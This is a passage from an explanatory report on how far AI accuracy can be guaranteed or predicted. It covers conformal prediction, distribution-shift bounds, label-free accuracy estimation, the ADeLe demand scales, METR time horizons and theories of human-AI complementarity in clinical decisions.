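Barber and colleagues point out that the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if the ranges for older patients were right often enough to compensate. Patients would presumably prefer a guarantee for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

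Earlier theorems, which Barber and colleagues restate, show that no method can give such a guarantee for every possible population unless its ranges are infinitely wide on average. The exception is for exact combinations of features that recur among patients. When features such as age and blood pressure can take any value, no past patient matches the new one exactly. Data about past patients then provide no information about the new one unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. The Fragile Families Challenge had a similar problem because it had so many variables that almost every family was unique.

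*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the average outcome among people with one exact set of features. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, that average is the patient's probability of being ill. So even if a system's probabilities are well calibrated overall, there is no guarantee, without extra assumptions, that "80%" is right for a particular patient.

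A weaker guarantee would cover only groups above a certain size. Suppose a hospital wants ranges that are right at least 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of its patients. It could require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the failures fell in a single group with 10% of the patients, that group's failure rate would be at most 0.5/10, or 5%. But ranges with 99.5% coverage are usually much wider. Barber and colleagues' main theorem shows that no method is essentially better than this crude one if the guarantee must hold for all such groups and all populations.

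The hospital can get a stronger guarantee if it names the groups beforehand. For instance, it can apply the four steps separately to patients under 25, if it has enough of them. Barber and colleagues develop a method for groups of similar patients, such as everyone within a certain distance of one another on some measure. Someone still has to decide which similarities matter, and the wider the variety of groups, the harder it is to keep the ranges narrow.

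### Moving to a new setting

So far, the new cases have come from the same population as the test cases. A hospital that buys software tested elsewhere can't assume this. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound for such cases of distribution shift. It assumes that the software's rule for telling ill from healthy belongs to some known family of rules, and that some single rule in the family works well in both places. Leaving out terms for the limited number of cases, the bound is

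*error in the new setting* ≤ *error in the old setting* + ½*d* + *λ*.

Ordinary testing gives the old error. The distance *d* measures how much the two sets of inputs differ, based on how often rules in this family disagree on them. Two rules may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and ½*d* is the largest such difference for any pair of rules in the family. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest sum of old-setting and new-setting error that any single rule in the family achieves.

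The proof compares the software with that best rule, *h*\*. In the new setting, the software can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at a rate at most ½*d* higher in the new setting than in the old one, and in the old setting they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The software's error in the new setting is therefore at most its error in the old setting plus ½*d* plus *λ*, where *λ* is the sum of *h*\*'s errors in the two settings.

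A hospital can estimate *d* without knowing the right answers. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell which setting each case came from; the more often it succeeds, the further apart the settings are. But *λ* depends on the error of *h*\* in the new setting, which the hospital can't measure without the right answers there.

Suppose two hospitals take identical-looking X-rays but disagree about which findings count as an illness, so they would label 30% of the images differently. Because the images look the same, the distance *d* is zero. Any single rule is wrong at one of the hospitals on each disputed image, so *λ* is at least 30%. Software that is perfect at the first hospital has a 30% error rate at the second, and nobody could detect this from the second hospital's unlabelled data, however much they had.

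Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that estimating *λ* requires ground truth from the new setting, and that anyone with enough of it wouldn't need to rely on the old setting. In their experiments, a program classified product reviews as positive or negative, and they assumed that *λ* was small enough to ignore. This was reasonable because words of praise are much the same for kitchenware and clothing.

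Even so, the bound was too loose to give a useful estimate of accuracy. For the move from reviews of books or DVDs to reviews of clothing, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin flip. The bound was more useful for comparing settings, because larger distances went with more errors. A hospital could use it to decide which of several outside tests is most relevant, but not to state how accurate the AI will be.

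### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

Other methods try to estimate accuracy in the new setting using only unlabelled cases from it. Garg and colleagues prove that this is impossible without an assumption about what has changed. Even someone who knew everything about the old setting and all the inputs in the new one could not determine accuracy for every possible classifier unless the assumption also fixed how the right answers depend on the inputs.

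For example, suppose that half the patients at an old hospital are ill, and that an AI calls a patient ill whenever the X-ray looks abnormal. X-rays look abnormal for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so the AI is right 80% of the time. At a new hospital, only 36% of X-rays look abnormal, compared with 60% at the old one. There are at least two explanations:

| What stayed the same | Ill patients per 1,000 | Correct results per 1,000 |
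|---|---|---|
| How often ill and healthy patients have abnormal X-rays | 100 | 720 |
| How often a normal or abnormal X-ray means illness | 350 | 830 |

The inputs are identical in both rows, but accuracy is 72% in one and 83% in the other. The first row shows "label shift", in which only the prevalence changes. The second shows "covariate shift", in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of disease for any given input doesn't. An estimator that is right about one will be wrong about the other, and you can't tell from the X-rays alone which shift has happened.

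*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods assume the second kind of change. The simplest method reweights the cases in the original test. If older patients are twice as common in the new setting, each older patient in that test counts double. But the way staff record data may change at the same time as the patients do, and a change in recording can alter what an input means.

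#### Confidence and agreement

Garg and colleagues propose estimating an AI's accuracy on new cases from its stated confidence. If the AI was right in 80% of the old cases, their method sets a confidence threshold that 80% of those cases exceed. If 65% of the new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 65%. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, but the threshold has to remain suitable in the new setting.

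The estimates were typically within six points of the true accuracy on many tests with image and text classifiers from before 2022, including tests on blurred images and newly collected versions of familiar data sets. The method did worse when the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes within known categories, where an AI's confidence can be just as high as it is for familiar subtypes. On four such data sets, the average error of the method's best version ranged from 7 to 18 points.

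Another way to estimate a model's error rate in a new setting is to train two models in the same way but with different random choices, and measure how often they disagree there. On the same four data sets, this estimate was off by 21 to 30 points on average. It misses cases where both models make the same mistake.

A more refined approach compares many models by plotting how often each pair agrees on the old cases against how often it agrees on the new ones. If these points form a straight line, the models' accuracies on old and new cases often lie on nearly the same line, so a user can predict a model's new accuracy from its old one. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found this pattern in language models that answer questions, even when they had different base models. On image data, the method's predictions were off by about 2% of the true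 accuracy for one recollected data set and about 15% for a large set of corrupted images. But for most of the image data sets, the tests left out shifts from old to new data where agreement was only weakly correlated. A user could apply the same filter without knowing the correct answers, but would then have no estimate for the excluded shifts.

#### Language models with shared errors

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer roughly 60% of the time. If wrong answers were spread at random over three options, they would match a third of the time. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. More accurate models may therefore provide less independent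 evidence about one another's errors.

In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models classified pupils' mistakes in 100 items from maths tutoring dialogues. The study measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human reference answers at only 0.52 to 0.60. Two human raters had agreed at about 0.6 before they resolved their differences, so the reference answers may contain errors too. But a school that judged the models only by their agreement with one another would have overestimated how well they matched the human answers.

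*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) tries to get around a model's biases by using a second, more general model. The method combines the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and treats the result as a substitute for ground truth. The paper reports better estimates than earlier methods across various data sets. Ideally, the two models' errors would be unrelated, but the findings on correlated errors give some reason to doubt that they are.

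Language models can also predict where another model will fail. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used such predictions to rank 15 domains by accuracy for each of four text classifiers, which is easier than estimating the accuracy in each domain. The rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed a lot between domains and when the predicted failures matched the real ones. A user can't check either condition directly without some ground truth.

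Labelled answers from elsewhere don't necessarily help. *Circe* (2026) tested two methods that learn from such answers to recognise when a language model is wrong. On four sets of questions, they ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 46% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Three methods that used the model's internal signals without labels did better, though the guaranteed minimum across all four sets was only 55%. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) adds that an estimator trained on existing models may have to assess a new one that behaves unlike any of them. This could happen whenever a supplier replaces the model behind a product.

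Errors in these estimates can lean consistently in one direction. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a standard estimate that corrects for observed differences between old and new maths problems. The estimate was too optimistic when the new problems mainly had different numbers, and even more so when they required different reasoning.

### How far the assumptions can be tested

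These results derive an expected accuracy from a measurement and an assumption. A hospital can check some of the assumptions quite well and others hardly at all.

To sample randomly, the hospital can choose X-rays by lottery from all those it takes, instead of using whichever are easiest to find. It can also avoid counting several readings of one X-ray as separate cases. But it can't sample next year's patients, so a guarantee about them still assumes that the population won't change. Conformal prediction has the same problem, because it requires past and future cases to be exchangeable.

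The reference answers may also contain errors. If 1% of them are wrong, a perfect system will appear to be wrong in 1% of cases, which makes it impossible to confirm an error rate of 1 in 10,000. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes the opposite danger, that genuine failures can go unnoticed because people often attribute the last few errors on an old benchmark to faulty reference answers. Experts can re-examine the disputed answers, but this won't reveal cases where the AI and the reference answer share a mistake.

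One way to test whether the inputs have changed, without needing the correct answer for any case, is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it succeeds, the inputs have changed, though not necessarily in a way that affects accuracy. If it fails, they may still have changed, because the change may be too subtle for that classifier or the sample may be too small.

Testing whether the inputs still mean the same thing is much harder, because it requires ground truth from the new setting. Estimating the *λ* in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues also requires ground truth, as does checking whether a confidence threshold or a pattern of agreement still tracks accuracy. Selective labels can prevent these tests, for instance if the hospital orders ultrasounds only for children whom the AI flags.

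When an assumption can't be tested, one can still calculate how much the answer depends on it. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* calculates the worst accuracy compatible with unobserved differences of various strengths. When the assumed difference was strong enough, the worst case fell to the true accuracy. A user would still have to judge what strength is plausible. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives statistical limits on the chance that an AI agent completes a dangerous task, but warns against treating them as unconditional claims of safety. The limits depend on assumptions that audits don't test, and can change substantially when those assumptions change.

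The hospital can check the AI's accuracy most directly by giving ultrasounds to a random sample of its own patients, whatever the AI's output. With 100 children, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. That is wide, but it doesn't rely on the hospital resembling the ones where the developers tested their software.

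## Predicting accuracy from the task and the system

A hospital that tests an AI on a random sample of its patients gets one average. That average doesn't show which future cases the AI will get wrong, and the hospital needs another test before it can use the AI for anything else. A theory that related success to features of the case could do better. The most developed attempt so far is by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They point out that the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on a set of competition maths problems, but that nobody can infer from this whether it will solve a particular problem in the set, even one known to be very easy. Their method describes each question by what it demands and each AI by what it can do, and compares the two.

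### Putting ability and difficulty on one scale

Psychologists have long made this comparison for people who sit exams. Item response theory, their standard method for analysing test results, places a person's ability *a* and a question's difficulty *d* on the same scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *d*))).

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 12% when it is two units lower. Other versions of the model add a parameter for how steeply the chance falls as questions get harder, and another for the chance of guessing correctly.

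The theory estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, from a table of who answered which questions correctly. It therefore can't estimate the difficulty of a question that nobody has answered yet, which is the kind a doctor would want a prediction for. The estimates also depend on who took the test. Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in the supplement to the *Nature* version that this matters less when the test takers are people, because the human population is fairly stable, whereas each new generation of AI systems could change the results.

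Zhou and colleagues instead work out a question's difficulty from its content. They wrote 18 rubrics that each score one demand from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need. The levels are meant to reflect how rare the necessary ability is. A group of 100 people should almost certainly include someone who can answer at level 2, while level 4 takes a group of 10,000. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

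The language model GPT-4o used the rubrics to score 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its scores agreed well with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues call the scored collection ADeLe. They ran 15 language models on it, and the share of questions answered correctly ranged from 10% for OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to 84% for its reasoning model o1.

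To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers select, at each level, the questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. They then fit a curve to the share of these questions the model answers correctly, which falls as the level rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve reaches 50%. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, based on almost 3,800 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If the test included hundreds of copies of each level-5 question, the model's overall accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change.

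Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a system whose abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question whose demands on those scales are (0, 4, 1, 0). The system exceeds the first, third and fourth demands, but its second ability is 2 and the question requires 4. They predict that it will fail and attribute the failure to the second ability. Improving the other three abilities wouldn't help. Raising the second to 4 would help, but the system would still fail half the questions at that level.

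### How good the predictions are

One way to turn these comparisons into a single probability is to apply the Rasch formula to each scale and average the results. The four scales in the example give 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues suggest the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four numbers. Leaving guessing aside, this gives 52%, which is high for a question that the system is supposed to fail, because the three high probabilities offset most of the effect of the low one. The problem is worse with 18 scales. If 17 of the probabilities are 95% and one is 12%, the geometric mean is 85%.

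For their main method, Zhou and colleagues train a separate predictor, called an assessor, on each model's results, without using this formula or the abilities. The assessor takes a question's 19 ratings and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3.

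They evaluated the assessors in two ways. The first is the same kind of ranking score that Lee and colleagues used for their X-ray software. It measures how often the assessor rates a question that the model got right above one that it got wrong, and guessing would score 50%. The second is calibration error. Questions are grouped by predicted probability, and the error is the average gap between each group's average prediction and its actual success rate.

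For familiar benchmarks, they trained each assessor on nine tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest. They also held out entire tasks, and then entire benchmarks, to see how well the predictions carried over to new material. For comparison, they trained one predictor on numerical representations of the words in each question, and fine-tuned a small language model to predict success from the full text. The table shows ranking scores, with calibration errors in percentage points in brackets. Both are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

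| Basis of the prediction | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 84% (1.1) | 81% (2.2) | 75% (3.7) |
| Word representations | 81% (3.2) | 74% (4.7) | 48% (11.4) |
| Fine-tuned language model | 84% (4.3) | 79% (7.5) | 69% (12.1) |

On familiar benchmarks, the fine-tuned model ranked questions as well as the demand ratings did, but it took 300 hours to train, compared with four seconds for the assessor. The ratings had a clearer advantage on new benchmarks, especially in calibration. The formula did worse than the assessor even on the familiar questions used to estimate the abilities. Its best version had a ranking score of 76% and a calibration error of about 11 points. Deriving success from abilities and demands, the part of the method that most resembles a theory, is therefore noticeably less accurate than fitting a predictor to the data.

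A single difficulty rating provides much of the predictive power of the 18 rubrics. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. An assessor that used only this rating had a ranking score of about 70% on new benchmarks, compared with 75% for one that used all 18 rubrics. The rubrics are more useful for explaining why a model fails.

Averaging the assessor's probabilities over a class of questions gives an expected accuracy without requiring the right answers. If the assessor gives 90% for 600 questions and 60% for another 400, the expected accuracy is 78%. The calibration errors suggest that such estimates would often be within a few points of the true accuracy, even on new benchmarks, where the error for GPT-4o was 5.8 points. But errors on individual benchmarks could be larger than these average errors, and a ranking score of 75% means that the assessor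 is much less reliable about single questions.

Publicity for the method has described the results more favourably. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks, and AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, a press release, quotes one of the researchers as saying "around 90%". In the tables of the 2025 version, 88% is the ranking score for GPT-4o on familiar benchmarks, and its score on new ones is 83%. A ranking score also differs from accuracy, because o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would be 84% accurate but would have a ranking score of 50%.

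Predictions were also less accurate for the models most people would want to use. The ranking score for o1 fell from 85% on familiar benchmarks to 71% on new ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to having too few questions that were hard enough for the best models, and to many of the benchmarks making quite different demands from one another. They expect a broader collection to bring predictions for new benchmarks up to the level for familiar ones. That is plausible, but confirming it would require building the collection.

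### Time as the only variable

Some questions are hard only because they are long. Ten simple additions marked as a single question require no more arithmetic skill than one. But a model that gets each addition right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues included the volume scale partly to account for this.

METR, a US organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's difficulty only by how long skilled people take to complete it. It has an AI attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve for how the AI's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time increases. The AI's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve reaches 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter human time at which the curve is at 80%. The AI itself may finish much faster or slower. A 50% horizon is similar to an ability on one of Zhou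 and colleagues' scales, with time as the only demand.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a theory of these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an AI has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps, all equally risky, and failing at any one of them ruined the whole task. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

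2^(−*t*/*h*).

An AI with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 71% of half-hour tasks.

If this were true, a single measurement would be enough to derive accuracy for tasks of any length. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* · log₂(1.25), so the 80% horizon is about 32% of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is only about 1.4% of the 50% horizon. Deriving these figures would be useful to someone who needs high accuracy, because testing for rare failures takes many cases.

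METR's results for the model Claude Opus 4.5 don't fit the theory. On METR's original set of tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. A constant failure rate would therefore give it an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. One can draw a curve of the type that METR uses through its two horizons and compare it with Ord's:

| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the curve through METR's horizons |
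|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |

For 27-minute tasks, the theory would predict a 6% failure rate, but the actual rate is about 20%. For tasks longer than the 50% horizon, it would predict too many failures.

Measurement error could explain part of the gap. Both horizons come from a single fitted curve, and its upper end is based on few very long tasks. But if the failure rate were constant, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of about 84 minutes, less than a third of METR's estimate. So the results are good evidence against one constant failure rate for this model across these tasks.

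They don't refute the idea that the failure rate is constant within each task, because the rate could differ between tasks. Suppose that 30% of tasks are of a kind on which the model has a half-life of 20 minutes, meaning that its chance of success halves with every 20 minutes of task length. On the other 70%, its half-life is 10 hours. Its success rate on 27-minute tasks would be

0.3 × 2^(−27/20) + 0.7 × 2^(−27/600) ≈ 80%,

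and the same sum for 289-minute tasks gives about 50%. These are METR's two figures, even though every task follows Ord's rule. The proportions are invented and many others would fit as well, so this doesn't show that Ord was right about the mechanism. It does show that the curve could be flat because the model is much better at some tasks than at others of the same length.

### Uneven ability across similar tasks

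In the invented example, the success rate on 27-minute tasks averages 80%, but it is 39% for one kind of task and 97% for the other. A user with a 27-minute task would need to know which kind it is, and could not tell from its length.

The demand ratings can distinguish tasks that take equally long. Zhou and colleagues' assessors had a ranking score of 75% on new benchmarks when they used all 19 ratings, and 64% when they used only volume, atypicality and unguessability. Knowing what a question requires therefore improves predictions of success beyond knowing how long, unusual and guessable it is. The scales also show differences between models that an average over all questions would combine into one number. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step did better in logic, mathematics and identifying relevant information.

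Other differences remain even between questions with identical ratings. A small change in wording can change a model's answer but would not normally change the question's ratings. A model may have memorised one question but not a similar one, and many models can answer the same question differently on different occasions. In one example from the supplement, a 68-year-old woman whose breast cancer has spread to her bones wants help with back pain so that she can take fewer painkillers, and the model has to choose the best osteopathic technique from ten options. The human raters and GPT-4o both rated this question as demanding the highest level of applied knowledge, and GPT-4o then answered it correctly. It may have had the required knowledge or guessed, or the question may have been easier than its rating suggested.

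Better ratings could reduce some of this uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues also note that their assessors look worse than they are because the AI graders that decided whether answers were right made mistakes. But if a model's answer to the same question varies at random, nobody can predict every answer from a description of the question. That limit comes from the AI itself, whereas in the Fragile Families Challenge it came from the lives that researchers were trying to predict.

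### From exam questions to decisions

An assessor is a form of measurement, because Zhou and colleagues fitted it to a model's results on thousands of questions. The method therefore can't predict the accuracy of a system that nobody has tested. But measurements can support predictions about new cases, as when physicists measure a constant in one place and use it to make predictions elsewhere. A predictor should be judged on cases that played no part in fitting it, and the assessors worked moderately well on new benchmarks.

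Predictions based on question ratings carry over to a new setting only if questions with the same ratings are equally hard for the model in both settings. This is a version of the covariate-shift assumption. Zhou and colleagues tested it by moving from one benchmark to another, a much smaller change than moving from benchmarks to use in a hospital.

The questions listed on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project website, *ADeLe v1.0*, are far from professional practice. They include 411 questions on health and 362 on law from a general test called MMLU-Pro, 556 medical calculations, and 910 questions from a law school admission test. Such questions already contain the relevant facts and have agreed answers. In practice, a doctor has to find the relevant facts, often by talking to a frightened patient, and a judge may face witnesses who lie. The collection has few questions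 that require understanding other people's minds, and its current rubrics cover only text, not images such as X-rays.

A hospital could apply the rubrics to its own written cases and distrust the predictions if the cases made demands that were rare in the original collection. As with other checks that use only the inputs, finding only common demands wouldn't show that the predictions were reliable, because the cases could still be hard in ways that the rubrics don't cover.

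*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used the scales to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few of the questions. Bean and colleagues rated all the questions on 16 of the scales, chose a small sample with varied demands, and used the model's results on the sample to estimate its results on the rest. With 0.25% of the questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six tasks, the estimates were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. With 2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the estimates were off by 2.9 points. This is encouraging because the demand ratings seem useful to people who didn't design them. But predicting an average score is easier than predicting single answers, and the model first had to answer some of the benchmark's questions, with known solutions.

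Models are also replaced faster than anyone can study them. All 15 in the original experiment have newer successors, and an assessor trained on one model's results may not work for the next. Zhou and colleagues trained a single assessor on all 15 models, with the model's name as an extra input, and it did about as well as the separate assessors, but the name doesn't help predict the results of a model that wasn't in the training data. The demand ratings remain valid when a supplier replaces a model, so testers can run the new model on the old questions and then train a new assessor in seconds. A reduced collection of 6,179 questions gave similar ability profiles, which lowers the cost of testing. Testers will also need harder questions for stronger models, and demand levels above 5 to rate those questions.

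For AI-assisted decisions, the most serious omission is what the person does with the AI's answer. An assessor predicts only whether that answer will be right, but the accuracy of the final decision depends on both. In the knee-scan data described earlier, radiologists who were wrong at first usually kept their answer even when the AI was right. An assessor that perfectly predicted when the AI would be right would still not have predicted this.

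An assessor might still help people decide when to rely on an AI, because people are poor at judging this themselves. The supplement cites a study by Nicholas Carlini in which people were only slightly better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would answer correctly. In another study it cites, people overestimated language models' performance, particularly that of larger models when the stakes were high. A doctor who saw a low predicted probability of success could ignore the AI's answer or check it more carefully. Zhou and colleagues suggest similar uses, such as withholding answers that are likely to be wrong, but in their experiments they measured only the models' answers, not decisions by people who had seen the predictions.

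## When combining a human with an AI improves accuracy, in theory

Several theories model how people use an AI's answers. Some give conditions for complementarity, in which a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Others predict how accurate people will be under a protocol nobody has tried.

### Eight patterns in two clinical data sets

Campagner and colleagues build their theory on the eight reliance patterns. The table gives the counts for two of their seven clinical data sets. One is the knee scans described earlier. In the other, orthopaedists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays with help from a real AI system.

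| Human at first | AI | Final decision | Knee scans | Spinal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 10 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 9 |
| wrong | right | right | 46 | 38 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 5 |
| right | wrong | right | 202 | 45 |
| right | right | wrong | 11 | 16 |
| right | right | right | 947 | 161 |

Each accuracy can be found by adding the counts. For the X-rays, the orthopaedists were right at first in 5 + 45 + 16 + 161 = 227 of 288 readings (79%). The AI was right in 224 (78%) and the final decision in 254 (88%), so the combination was more accurate than either alone. For the knee scans, the same sums give the figures reported earlier, with the final decisions (77%) less accurate than the AI alone (80%).

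Campagner and colleagues explain such differences with three conditions:

- **Human Correction:** when the final decision sides with the human against the AI, it is right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic Correction:** when the final decision sides with the AI against the human, it is right more often than wrong.
- **Agreement:** when the human and the AI give the same answer, the final decision never departs from it.

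Their Theorem 1, mentioned at the start of the report, is that if Agreement holds, there is complementarity exactly when both kinds of correction hold. On the knee scans, Human Correction failed because the radiologists were right to override the AI in 202 readings and wrong to do so in 238. Algorithmic Correction held, because switching to the AI's answer was right in 46 readings and wrong in 21. On the X-rays, both conditions held. Overrides were right in 45 readings and wrong in 9, and switches were right in 38 and wrong in 5.

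But Agreement failed on the X-rays. In 26 readings, the orthopaedists abandoned an answer that they and the AI shared, wrongly in 16 readings and rightly in 10. Theorem 4 covers such cases. To derive it, subtract the number of right answers by the AI from the number of right final decisions. The readings in which both were right cancel out, which leaves

*final* − *AI* = (right overrides − wrong overrides) − (shared right answers abandoned − shared wrong answers corrected).

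The difference between the final decisions and the human's first judgements has the same form, with switches in place of overrides:

| | Final minus AI | Final minus human |
|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | (202 − 238) − (11 − 1) = −46 | (46 − 21) − (11 − 1) = +15 |
| Spinal X-rays | (45 − 9) − (16 − 10) = +30 | (38 − 5) − (16 − 10) = +27 |

Under Theorem 4, complementarity occurs exactly when both differences are positive, which is the definition of complementarity with its terms rearranged. Its counts require the same ground truth as calculating the accuracies directly, so, like Theorem 1, it can help explain a result but not predict one. On the knee scans, most of the shortfall against the AI came from the 238 wrong overrides.

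The X-ray result is weak evidence of what to expect elsewhere. The study used only 12 X-rays, so the gain might not recur with other images. The count of 288 readings also doesn't fit the paper's description of the study, since seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays would produce 84.

### What the counts suggest about human error

In four of the seven data sets, including the knee scans, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the accuracy of the final decisions fell between the two. Human Correction did not hold in any of the four. If it had, then under Agreement the final decisions would have been more accurate than the AI, and therefore more accurate than the clinicians too, so there would have been complementarity.

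Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest a different explanation. In these four data sets, the clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI, and were wrong more often than right when they did. A more accurate AI makes this outcome more likely even if people's behaviour doesn't change, because the AI is right in more of the disagreements.

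Many researchers aim for "appropriate reliance", which Campagner and colleagues define as following right advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting wrong advice more often than following it. Meeting this definition isn't enough for complementarity. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 400 patients, and the AI is right about 300 of them. The doctor follows 160 of the 300 right recommendations and rejects 60 of the 100 wrong ones, which meets the definition. But the doctor has overridden the AI wrongly 140 times and rightly 60 times, so the final decisions are less accurate than the AI's.

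Appropriate reliance isn't necessary for accuracy to improve either. In one data set, clinicians watched endoscopy videos to assess the activity of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its advice 345 times and followed it 174 times. Their accuracy still rose from 83% to 84%, above the AI's 80%.

However, the AI may not have caused all of this gain of 70 right answers over 4,336 judgements. A net 37 of them came from cases in which the clinician and the AI had first agreed. In 52 of these cases both were wrong and the clinician then switched to the right answer, while in 15 both were right and the clinician switched to the wrong one. A second look at the video is a more likely explanation for the 52 corrections than the AI's answer, which was wrong. To separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look, researchers would need a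 comparison group that judged each video twice without AI.

People often see an AI's recommendation straight away, so they have no earlier judgement of their own to record. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, analyse this case by sorting decisions into four groups: those where the person rightly follows the AI, wrongly follows it, rightly overrides it or wrongly overrides it. The AI's accuracy is the share of decisions where the person rightly follows or wrongly overrides it. The accuracy of the final decisions is the share where the person rightly follows or rightly overrides it. The person therefore improves on the AI exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones, the same threshold as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

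A person who overrides an AI at random is unlikely to meet this threshold. If the AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the person overrides a random tenth of its answers, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%.

### Why no simple rule guarantees an improvement

Campagner and colleagues let the final decision depend on anything the human knows about the case. A simple rule for combining the human's and the AI's answers can achieve much less.

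One such rule gives each party a fixed weight. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, studied rules that combine human and AI linearly, and identified conditions under which complementarity is impossible. The basic difficulty is easy to derive. Suppose that on every kind of case the team's error rate is 30% of the human's error rate plus 70% of the AI's. The same must then be true of the overall error rates. If the human is wrong in 24% of cases and the AI in 20%, the team is wrong in

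0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 20% = 21.2%.

Whatever the weights, a result of this kind lies between the two error rates. To beat both, the team has to give more weight in each case to whichever of the two is better at it. Suppose half the cases are routine and half are unusual. The AI errs in 10% of routine cases and 30% of unusual ones, while the human errs in 38% of routine cases and 10% of unusual ones. Their overall error rates are still 20% and 24%, but a team that followed the AI on routine cases and the human on unusual ones would err in only 10%.

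This argument applies to averages of error rates, not to averages of estimates of a quantity, such as a patient's blood pressure. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, averaging them partly cancels the errors. When the two errors are unrelated and typically the same size, the typical error of the average is about 29% smaller than that of either estimate.

Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged in this way, and a rule for combining them can lower accuracy. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right about 80 of 100 patients. They are wrong about different patients, so they disagree about 40 and are both right about the other 60. The hospital classifies a patient as ill if either of them does. If all 40 disputed patients are ill, the hospital is right about all 100. If all 40 are healthy, it is right about only 60, which is worse than the doctor or the AI alone. Both accuracies are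 80% in either case, so the hospital can't use them to work out which case it is in.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove a more general result in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that the human and the AI each give a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no question, and that a fixed, non-random rule turns the two probabilities into a final answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, there is some situation in which it is right less often than the less accurate of the two.

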